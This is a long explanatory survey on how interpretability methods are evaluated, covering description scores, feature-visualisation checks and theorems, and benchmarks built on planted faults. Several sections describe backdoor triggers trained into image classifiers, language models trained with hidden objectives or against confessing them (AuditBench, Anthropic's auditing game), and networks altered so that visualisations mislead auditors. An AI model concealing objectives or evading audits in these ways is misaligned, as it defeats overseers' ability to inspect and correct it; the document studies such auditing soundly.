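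Suppose 50 of 1,000 unseen photographs activate a unit, and all 50 show dogs. A description of the unit, such as "dog", can be scored by how well it predicts which photographs activate it. Precision is the share of photographs fitting the description that activate the unit. Recall is the share of activating photographs that fit the description, which is 100% for "dog" in this example. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating photographs that don't fit the description.

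| Description | Photographs that fit | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| "Poodle" | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "Dog" | 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

"Animal" has the highest recall and "poodle" the highest precision. Only a score that penalises both false positives and false negatives puts "dog" clearly ahead. Balanced accuracy ranks "dog" first, but it still gives "animal" a fairly high score of 0.82, even though seven out of eight of the predictions from "animal" are wrong.

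Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of the scores themselves. The first randomly deletes half of the positive labels from a correct set, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The second adds false positive labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The common practice of showing raters only the most activating images and asking whether the description fits them failed because it measures recall alone. AUC, the probability that a random positive example outranks a random negative one, also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 forced-choice task, which the machine interpretability score automates, as a close relative of AUC.

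Different scores can also favour different methods. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, described autoencoder features in the vision part of Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. The usual way to do this is to show a language model the images that most activate a feature, either with inactive areas masked or with a heatmap. Masking had a higher IoU on unseen photographs (0.211 against 0.198), while heatmaps had a higher AUC on images that another model generated from the descriptions (0.791 against 0.723). An author could therefore justify recommending either method by reporting only one of these scores.

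Their alternative is to feed the model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations, and prompt the model to describe the image. This did worse on most scores, but it avoided mistaking one feature for another that often appears with it. The usual approach may describe a feature for branches as "bird" if the pictures it uses show birds on branches. Testing the description on new photographs can't fully expose this error, because birds sit on branches in those too.

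### Scoring well without reading the description

A description score should also depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on Neuronpedia's stored results for GPT-2 Small. In fuzzing, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens match the description. Chen's rule, which ignores the description and counts the marks, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 random features, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

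The rule works because of how the program builds the test. In activating passages, the program marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the peak activation, on average 1.9 of them. In the other passages, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in a typical activating passage, on average 3.6. Chen's rule needs this second number as an input. A version without this input still scored 0.902 on another 500 features in a preregistered test, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

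A score of 0.838 is not strong evidence for the descriptions, because a program can beat it without reading them. This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of the one original model that Chen could rerun barely changed. Chen also doesn't find that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong.

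Chen therefore proposes that a score count as evidence only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description, and falls to that rule's level or below when the descriptions are shuffled between features. Predictions by a commercial model called Jev clearly passed the shuffling test. On passages cut at random places, their average correlation with the true activations was 0.331 when Jev read the right description and 0.013 when it read a shuffled one. An earlier example of the need for such controls appears in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which reports that a new method raised an automatic interpretability score even for randomly generated matrices, so a direct comparison would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

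A score can pass these tests and still be too unstable to use for choosing features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated description scoring on two language models while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or their wording. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For one type of score on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 per cent.

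Average scores were fairly stable across random draws, but the rankings of features changed considerably. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. This may be partly because many features are about equally good, so small errors can reorder them. An author who prints the ten highest-scoring features has followed a clear rule, but another draw would probably have produced a different ten. Scoring those ten again on fresh examples would show how much luck contributed to their high scores.

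## Do networks process visualisations like natural images? A check and a proof

Most of the computed scores above are based on how a synthetic image looks or what label a network gives it. But a network can give an image the right label for unusual reasons, and we would learn little from such an image about how the network recognises photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared how each layer of a network processes synthetic images and photographs. They also proved that a reader can be sure of learning only a little, even from a perfect search for the strongest activation. Three of the five authors had worked on the 2021 experiments with people.

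### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses GoogLeNet's output units, one for each ImageNet class, because it is clear what they should respond to. The output unit for cats is trained to respond to cats, whereas nobody knows for certain what a unit in a middle layer should respond to. Photographs of cats share paws, whiskers and fur, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. If a synthetic image shows what makes the network recognise a cat, it should activate many of those units too.

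To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues listed all the activations in a layer for each of two images and calculated the Spearman correlation between the lists. This replaces every activation by its rank within its own list and measures how well the ranks agree. For n activations without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of activation i. The result is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five units have activations of 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph, and 90, 50, 10, 20 and 0 for a synthetic image. Only the third and fourth units swap ranks, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The synthetic image activates the units far more strongly, as such images often do, but this doesn't affect the ranks.

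A correlation of, say, 0.3 means little by itself, because unrelated photographs also have something in common. The researchers therefore rescaled the results using two baselines:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, d is the average between photographs of different classes, and s is the average between photographs of the same class. A score of 0 means that synthetic images of cats are no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of pizza are. A score of 1 means that they are as similar to cat photographs as other cat photographs are.

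The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in simple features such as textures. But they think it should match them in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for parts of objects and complex concepts. The rise near the end is weak reassurance, because the program built each image to activate its class's output, so some similarity close to the output is expected whatever happened in earlier layers.

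### How solid the result is

The researchers estimated that running every comparison would take about 1,800 years, so they sampled. They drew ten of the 1,000 classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared every fifth pair of synthetic image and photograph. They published the code for the draw, including the seed, 42. Programmers often use this number by default, so the team is unlikely to have tried several seeds and kept the one with the worst images. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

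Ten classes is still a small sample. The shaded band around the published curve reflects variation between neighbouring layers, so it doesn't show how much the curve would change with ten other classes.

The scores for early layers are also noisy. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions), and the correlation compares them position by position, so two photographs with cats in different places may correlate little more than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. If s were 0.12 and d were 0.10, an error of 0.005 in v would shift the score by 0.25. The team left out the few layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. The exact values for early layers mean little, but scores near 0 across so many layers are unlikely to be just noise.

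A reviewer asked whether synthetic images fail only because they are unlike the network's training photographs. The team recalculated the baselines with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes that classifiers label somewhat less accurately, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

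This makes mild unfamiliarity a poor explanation. But the team compared the unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas it compared the synthetic images with ImageNet photographs. Paintings of ImageNet's classes would be a closer control. If paintings of cats also scored near 0 against photographs of cats, a low score would not mean that an image fails to show a cat.

### What failing and passing mean

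Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers one method and the output units of one network. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results. A researcher could extend the check to units inside the network, such as the curve detectors or the fur unit, by replacing the photographs of a class with photographs that strongly activate the unit.

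The check also counts every activation in a layer, including those that have nothing to do with the class. A photograph of a cat on a sofa activates units that respond to upholstery. A synthetic image without the sofa therefore scores somewhat lower, even though the method is meant to isolate the cat, so a good visualisation can score below 1. A score near 0 is harder to explain this way, because photographs of the same class also have different backgrounds. A fairer version would weight each activation by its contribution to the output, much as VITAL does when it builds images for inner units.

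An image might fail the check and still be useful to people, as synthetic images of GoogLeNet's inner units were in the 2021 experiments. The evidence on output units fits the check better, since Fel and colleagues found no significant benefit from images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

The authors consider passing the check necessary but not sufficient. They compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot prove that a patient is healthy. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, yet a reader could have concluded from the top photographs for curve neuron 3b:379 that it detects clocks.

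### Images made to follow natural paths

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduced a method that does well on the check. The program starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and looks for

the image x that maximises a(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) stands for the activations in an early layer. The result is an exaggerated version of the photograph. The researchers tested 50 random classes on GoogLeNet, using Pearson correlation, which works with the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Conventional visualisations did badly again, which is some reassurance about the original sample of ten classes. The accentuated images were on average more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other, even without counting the photograph each had started from.

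This result is partly built in, because the penalty keeps the image close to a photograph in one of the layers being compared. It isn't completely built in, since a very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and a moderate penalty did best overall.

The paper also shows how an image based on a real photograph can mislead. In one example, a photograph of an iguana suppressed the "school bus" output more than most others. When the program starts from that photograph and maximises "school bus", the picture still changes substantially, so a reader might think that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends masking the picture to show only areas where the feature was present in the original photograph.

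The researchers then used 50 random units from layer 4e to test whether accentuated images help people. For each unit, they chose a photograph that activated it strongly but was unlike its top dataset example. Participants had to choose which of two other photographs, both similar to the chosen one, also activated the unit. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time without an explanation, 55.9 per cent with the top dataset example and 58.4 per cent with an accentuated image. The researchers report a significant advantage for accentuated images (p = 0.021), but for 17 of the 50 units, people did best with no explanation. The task was deliberately hard, so low scores are unsurprising. Still, accentuated images helped people only a little, even though they did better than real photographs on the check.

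Other developers have had similar aims. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a method by Tagade and Rumbelow that makes only weak assumptions about what images look like, so that the results follow more natural activation paths. VITAL directly matches the activations of real photographs, so it should do well on the check almost by design.

Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison on ResNet50. They plotted, in two dimensions, the activations just before the output for photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made by the method of Olah and colleagues all fell in one spot, away from every photograph, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the correct clusters. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. An image can therefore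 produce activations similar to those of photographs without being recognisable to people. Reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, so this plot is weaker evidence than a correlation for each layer.

### What a maximum reveals

Better images might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that any method based on maximising activation has a more basic limit. Let x be an image with d pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the unit's activation, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They define the visualisation as

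Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the images that activate the unit least and most, together with their activation values. The definition is generous because it assumes that the search finds the true extremes and that the reader knows how strongly each image activates the unit.

The reader is any rule D that turns these four items into a prediction of f(x) for every possible image. It could be a person's intuition or a very sophisticated program. Its error is the largest gap between its prediction and f(x) over all images.

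Proposition 1 gives a baseline. There is a rule whose error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

for any function. The rule always predicts the value halfway between f_min and f_max, without looking at either image.

Theorem 1 shows that no rule can guarantee an error below half the function's range for several broad classes of function, including neural networks. For every rule and every function f in such a class, the class contains a function f′ that has the same visualisation as f and on which the rule's error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2.

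Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the reader only has to say whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. For every rule and every non-constant function, the class again contains a function that has the same visualisation and for which the rule gives the wrong answer on at least one image.

An example with a single input shows why. Let x be the amount of fur in a picture, from 0 (none) to 1 (full of fur). Two units both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and each unit's output always increases with x.

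- Unit g shoots up to 0.99 by x = 0.01, then creeps up to 1.
- Unit h creeps up to 0.01 by x = 0.99, then shoots up to 1.

The visualisations of g and h are identical, with no fur at one end and maximum fur at the other. But at x = 0.5, g outputs about 0.995 and h about 0.005. If the reader predicts 0.5, the error is about 0.495 for both. A prediction of 0.9 is off by about 0.095 for g but 0.895 for h. The reader can't tell whether the activation is nearer the minimum or the maximum. Steeper jumps bring the unavoidable error arbitrarily close to 0.5. The published proof reaches exactly 0.5 by using functions with flat stretches, where many inputs tie for the minimum or maximum.

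The problem remains even if we know that a unit is a simple weighted sum. Suppose an image has two pixels, and one unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel while another outputs the darkness of the right pixel. A picture with a bright left pixel and a dark right pixel maximises both units, and the opposite picture minimises both. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. (Other pictures also maximise each unit, but making each unit depend very slightly on the other pixel would break the ties.) In this example, the best picture for each unit includes a pixel that has no effect on that unit, although Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation isolates what causes a response.

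*SPADE* (2023) gives another example, from a small trained network with two inputs. One neuron was active in two circular regions of different sizes. Standard visualisations always landed near the centre of the larger circle, so they did not show the neuron's response in the smaller one.

### Which assumptions help

Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly strong assumptions about the function. Their text mentions twelve classes of function, but the summary table lists ten. "No" means the visualisation can't guarantee a correct prediction.

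| What the reader knows about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Nearer maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average error on some data | No | No | No |
| It has a known limit L on its slope | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
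| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs rise | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed minimum error falls from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the slope can help more. In the fur example, suppose the reader knows that the slope never exceeds 1.5. The activation must then be below 0.5 when x is less than 1/3, and above 0.5 when x is more than 2/3. Between these points, it could be above or below 0.5. With a slope limit of 1, the function must be a straight line, so the reader knows it completely.

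Real networks vary in smoothness in this sense. Geirhos and colleagues note that a lower slope limit goes with more resistance to images designed to fool a network. In the 2023 comparison of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that synthetic images helped people significantly more on a ResNet-50 trained for such resistance than on an ordinary one. This fits the theory, although photographs still helped more on both networks.

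Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between simplicity and human understanding, using the 2023 results for 84 GoogLeNet units. They started from photographs that strongly activate each unit, ran activation maximisation, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit. People did better on units whose gradients changed direction less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when the team included later steps, and a second measure of linearity showed none (0.02, p = 0.86). The team plotted the correlation for every number of steps, which shows that the strong result depends on using only the first steps. They call the evidence preliminary.

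### How far the theorems reach

The theorems cover worst cases, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Even the row for networks that minimise average error has little bearing on networks trained on photographs, because the proof constructs the training data to fit whichever misleading function is required. It shows that some dataset would lead to g and another to h, but not that ImageNet would produce either.

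Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that networks could easily learn in ordinary training, not bizarre ones picked to prove a point. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how often training on real data produces misleading units.

In experiments, people did well above chance at predicting which of two photographs activates a GoogLeNet unit, even though Theorem 2 rules out a general guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with the theorem because a person's way of reading the visualisations may happen to suit those units. For every unit it suits, there is a possible function with the same visualisation for which that way of reading would fail. People can't tell from the visualisation alone which function produced it, but the experimenters could check their answers against real activations.

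The theorems are also about the worst image, whereas a researcher usually wants to be right about most photographs. Suppose a researcher writes down a rule for which photographs activate a unit, tests it on 100 new photographs drawn at random, and finds it right every time. If the rule were wrong for more than 3 per cent of photographs, the chance of a perfect result would be less than 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. This reasoning works even if the network is a black box. It doesn't contradict Theorem 2, since the rule may still be wrong about some images. Strong activations are rare, so testing how well the rule predicts them would require a separate sample of them.

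The theorems concern the true maximum of a unit's activation, but published images maximise activation minus a penalty, called a regulariser. Geirhos and colleagues note that for weighted sums a regulariser could make reliable prediction possible. In the example with two pixels, suppose the program starts from grey and the regulariser penalises every change. The program will then change only the pixel that affects the unit, so the two units will give different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also say that their theory rules out any modified method based on maximally activating images, which seems too strong given their remark about regularisers.

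Practitioners also use several diverse images and dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues answer that two simple functions can share the same five or ten peaks and still behave very differently nearby, so extra strongly activating images don't remove the problem. This argument is convincing when all the images come from the top of the activation range, but it applies less well to the photographs that Cammarata and colleagues sampled from the whole range for 3b:379. A sample like that would distinguish g from h because it would include pictures with a moderate amount of fur.

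### Exploring without confirming

Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisation a useful tool. In a summary of the paper, they recommend it for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise developers of new methods to run the layer comparison, and users to combine synthetic images with other methods, including dataset examples.

Their advice is stricter for regulators and others who audit a network they did not train. They consider visualisations unreliable for this purpose, because they showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its normal behaviour almost unchanged. Adding dataset examples may not solve this, because others have shown that people can manipulate those too. In the long run, the authors would like to see either methods that depart radically from activation maximisation or networks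 whose structure guarantees reliable visualisations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, draw a much broader conclusion and argue for spending less on the whole field. They list feature visualisation among several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and remark that images that aren't cherry-picked often look abstract and strange. The check and the theorems don't support such a broad conclusion, because they concern only maximally activating images. They leave open what researchers can learn by editing a network or by testing predictions on new inputs.

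*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images. Using five seeds, the paper shows that pictures from early layers resemble those from older image classifiers, and presents this as support for the view that some simple features occur in different kinds of network. Following the advice of Geirhos and colleagues would mean treating the resemblance as a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by pairing units whose pictures look alike, one from each network, and measuring whether the same photographs activate both.

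## Finding faults planted in a network

Nobody knows for certain what most units respond to, so researchers can't check whether a visualisation is right. They can create a known answer by training a false association into a network, for example that any picture with a fork in it shows a cicada. They then show visualisations of the network to people who don't know about the fork. If these people can name the fork, the visualisations have revealed something true about the network.

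*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this kind, with 12 faults planted in one ResNet-50. Each fault makes the network give a wrong label when a picture has a particular feature, called the trigger. The researchers drew the wrong labels at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and chose triggers that most people would recognise. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would give little reason to suspect a fault.

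| Kind of trigger (four faults each) | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted onto the picture | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | The look of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An everyday object in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style faults work on any picture, and the others work only on pictures of a particular subject. For example, a green star makes the network label a picture "orangutan" only if the picture shows a wallet. The everyday objects are the most realistic triggers, because any network trained on ImageNet learns similar associations, such as between forks and food.

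### Nine methods and a thousand people

The team compared nine methods, four of which were versions of activation maximisation. Each of the four visualised either the output unit for the wrong label or ten units in the layer before it that strongly raised that output. Each built its images with either Olah and colleagues' Fourier method or a small pattern-generating network called a CPPN.

The other five methods look for something that produces the wrong label when added to a photograph. TABOR tries to reconstruct the trigger, with penalties on its size. Adversarial patches are small synthetic images that work wherever they are pasted. Two methods called robust feature-level adversaries make such patches with an image generator to look more like real objects. SNAFUE searches about 265,000 pieces of natural images for ones that the network processes like those patches.

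The researchers used each method to make 100 images per fault and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective, so nobody could pick the images that looked most like the trigger. They ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined them all. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time on average.

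| Images shown | Result, averaged over the 12 faults |
|---|---|
| TABOR | No convincing success |
| Fourier, output unit or earlier units | No convincing success |
| CPPN, earlier units | Worse than CPPN on the output unit |
| CPPN, output unit | Among the best |
| Adversarial patches | Some success |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (both) | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Among the best |
| All nine together | 49%, the highest score |

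If people either know the trigger or guess among eight options, a score of 49 per cent means that they knew it about 42 per cent of the time. Scores also differed greatly between kinds of fault. No method generally revealed the style triggers. If people who saw all nine sets of images were only guessing on the four style triggers, they must have been right about 67 per cent of the time on the other eight faults.

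Combining methods gave better results than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in the combined survey also saw many more images per question, so some of the gain may come from the extra images. Casper and colleagues think variety matters because the methods rely on different assumptions about what images look like and fail on different faults.

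The two results for output units show that the choice of settings can change the conclusion about a method. The Fourier and CPPN versions visualised the same units in the same network but differed in how the program represented the image. Someone who tried only the Fourier version would conclude that activation maximisation can't reveal planted faults, while someone who tried only the CPPN version would conclude that it is one of the best tools for revealing them.

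Casper and his collaborators developed three of the four best methods, two of them after seeing which earlier method did best on these 12 faults. That gave their methods an advantage, although the researchers published the images from every method for every fault, including the failures.

They also tested 16 heatmap methods on an easier task, marking the patch trigger in photographs that already contained one. Only one method, which covers parts of the photograph in turn, consistently beat a simple program that traces edges.

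### Hints in the answer options

TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, yet for some style faults people seemed to choose the right answer more often than chance. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. For example, if an image is greenish and only two of the eight options are green, people who guess between those two will be right half the time when the trigger is one of them, even if they can't see the trigger in the image.

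The researchers made this harder by choosing wrong options with similar colours or meanings to the trigger. But the true baseline for any given fault could be above or below 12.5 per cent. They could have measured it by visualising the same classes in a copy of the network without the faults and asking the same questions. A method would then get credit only for the difference between the two scores.

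### The 2024 competition

A real investigator has no list of options to choose from. The follow-up competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024, included a challenge that did not provide such a list. It also offered $4,000 for a new method that beat the 49 per cent. According to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, entrants had to submit ten images or captions for each of the 12 faults, with code that reproduced them, and the organisers would then survey 100 people.

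MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists an entry by Yun and colleagues as the winner, with a new record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method trains an image generator to make patches that cause the network to give the wrong label but don't look like the class it names. By then, at least one method had revealed each of the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers were still hard to find.

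The record is weaker evidence than it seems because the organisers had published the 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust a method until its images showed them.

The second challenge avoided this problem by using four more faults in the network whose triggers were secret. Entrants knew that each trigger was an everyday object and which wrong label it produced. They could submit one guess per fault.

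| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen (using SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

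Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Few people would link carrots with drums by chance, so this is the best evidence from either study that such methods can reveal something the investigator doesn't know. The evidence covers only four faults of one kind in one network, and the guesses came from people who had developed or chosen the methods, not from crowd workers.

One guess scored as wrong, which linked boxing gloves to punching bags, may have been correct. The two often appear together, so the network may well have learned the association from ordinary photographs. The test counts such a guess as an error because nobody planted the association.

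Both entrants who found all four triggers used methods that compare the faulty network with an ordinary one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class's output is to many concepts, each given as a word or phrase, and picks out those that matter more to the faulty network. It doesn't make images. Comparing networks works well for planted faults, but someone investigating a natural fault rarely has a version of the network without it. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same fault.

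Tagade and Rumbelow's results are the most relevant to ordinary feature visualisation because their method is a form of activation maximisation. They found that simply maximising the class output tended to show the strong natural features of the class and obscure the trigger. Changing the objective did not eliminate the problem, and their entry came last of the four ranked in the main competition. A synthetic image can therefore look right for its class and still leave out a serious fault.

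### Useful compared with what?

Casper, who also objected to how researchers had picked circuits to study, wants the field to judge interpretability tools as engineers judge other tools. In his view, a picture that looks like a dog only suggests a hypothesis about a unit, and finding a few dog photographs that activate the unit adds little evidence. He considers a tool valuable when it helps someone do a useful job, such as predicting or fixing a failure, at least as well as the alternatives. He also argues that hand-picked examples lead developers to favour methods with good best-case results over methods that work well on average. Testing a tool on a fixed list of faults counters this, because every fault it misses lowers its score.

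The 2023 benchmark meets only part of this standard, since it mostly compares interpretability methods with one another. Casper and colleagues left out dataset examples, arguing that photographs can't reveal a trigger they don't contain. This is a good reason for green stars on wallets, but it is weak for forks, which ordinary photographs can contain. The fork trigger works 31 per cent of the time, so the network would label about 31 of 100 fork photographs as cicadas. An investigator who looked at the photographs labelled "cicada" might notice the forks. Dataset examples did better than synthetic images in the 2021 forced-choice experiments, so they are the obvious baseline here too.

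*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for language models, includes more of these competing methods. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. This doesn't require looking inside the model being investigated, so methods that do look inside have a strong rival.

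Usefulness is a good standard for deciding which tools to fund or use, but it differs from accuracy. The account of the curve detectors could be entirely correct without helping anyone find a fault, and an adversarial patch can expose a fault without showing what any particular unit responds to. A tool whose pictures are as accurate as ever can also stop being competitive because a rival has improved. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a current debate between researchers who tie their work to measurable safety tasks and others who want to understand networks completely, and suggests that both sides miss something. For judging whether a picture is accurate, the more valuable part of Casper's proposal is that the experimenter already knows which fault was planted.

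### Planted faults and natural ones

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting tends to create a strong association, so their planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones. *AuditBench* reports that models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and that more thorough training against confessing made models harder to investigate. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the fault.

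In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualisations of abnormally trained models differ from those of normal ones. Existing methods detected starkly abnormal models but struggled to detect subtly abnormal ones, and often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on both planted and natural dependencies in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency, including a bird detector whose score drops unless the bird is on a beach. Some dependencies were deliberately unusual, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing common biases. For example, one suit detector scores suits higher when women wear them. The agent forms a hypothesis, tests it by generating and editing images, and then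 predicts which new images will score high or low. If the predictions fail, it tries again, and these extra rounds improved its results.

The team created each dependency by attaching a rule to the output of an existing object detector, so the benchmark can't test visualisations of units inside a network. The agent also found dependencies that nobody had planted. CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings can't be compared with a known answer, but anyone can check them by making new images with and without the classroom or the crosswalk.

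Researchers have also found faults that nobody planted. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a vision transformer used graffiti to recognise freight cars, and that removing an internal feature reduced its reliance on graffiti with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers started from an image that contained the misleading cue, so the result shows that their method could trace a suspected fault, which is easier than discovering an unsuspected one.

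Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise closer to a real investigation. Researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective or giving them a list of possible answers. Three teams found the objective. They combined sparse autoencoders with other techniques, including searches of the training data, so their success can't be credited to any one tool.

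### False alarms and ordinary units

The image benchmark measured how often people found planted faults, but not how often they would report a fault in a healthy class. Every question included a correct trigger among its options, so nobody had to judge a healthy class. Suppose a method finds 12 of the 16 planted faults, but also suggests a false trigger for one in ten of the other 984 classes. It would then flag about 110 classes, of which only 12 would have a planted fault. Adding healthy classes to the survey, with "no fault" as an option, would measure how often people report faults that aren't there.

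Success on the benchmark shows that a method can reveal a strong association when the investigator knows which output to examine. The rest of the image may still be inaccurate, and the method may not work on an internal unit with several weaker responses.

Failure is hard to interpret too. Visualisations of the earlier units did badly, and some runs produced only grey images. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many units linked to the wrong label have little to do with the trigger. An accurate picture of such a unit would not show a fork, so a participant who fails to find the fork has not shown that the picture is wrong. To test pictures of inner units directly, researchers would have to train individual units to respond to known things. People could then describe, in their own words, images of those units and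 of untouched ones, without knowing which were which.

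## Noise controls and repeated runs

A planted fault gives researchers a known answer to look for. A network with random weights does too, because it has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong. Researchers can also repeat an analysis with a new seed or new data to see how much the explanation changes. In both the random-weight test and the repeated runs, researchers treat the explanation as an estimate that could have come out differently.

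### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis tested each small region separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 regions contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level.

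*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks produce similar false positives. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of the language model BERT, with random weights. Some of its activations still correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon.

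A correction doesn't help with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as sentiment, from a network's activations. Probes on the random network also did better than guessing, and probably not by luck. Even with random weights, the activations still carry information about a sentence's words, and "awful" is a good clue to a bad review. A probe can use such clues to classify film reviews without detecting anything that training did to the network.

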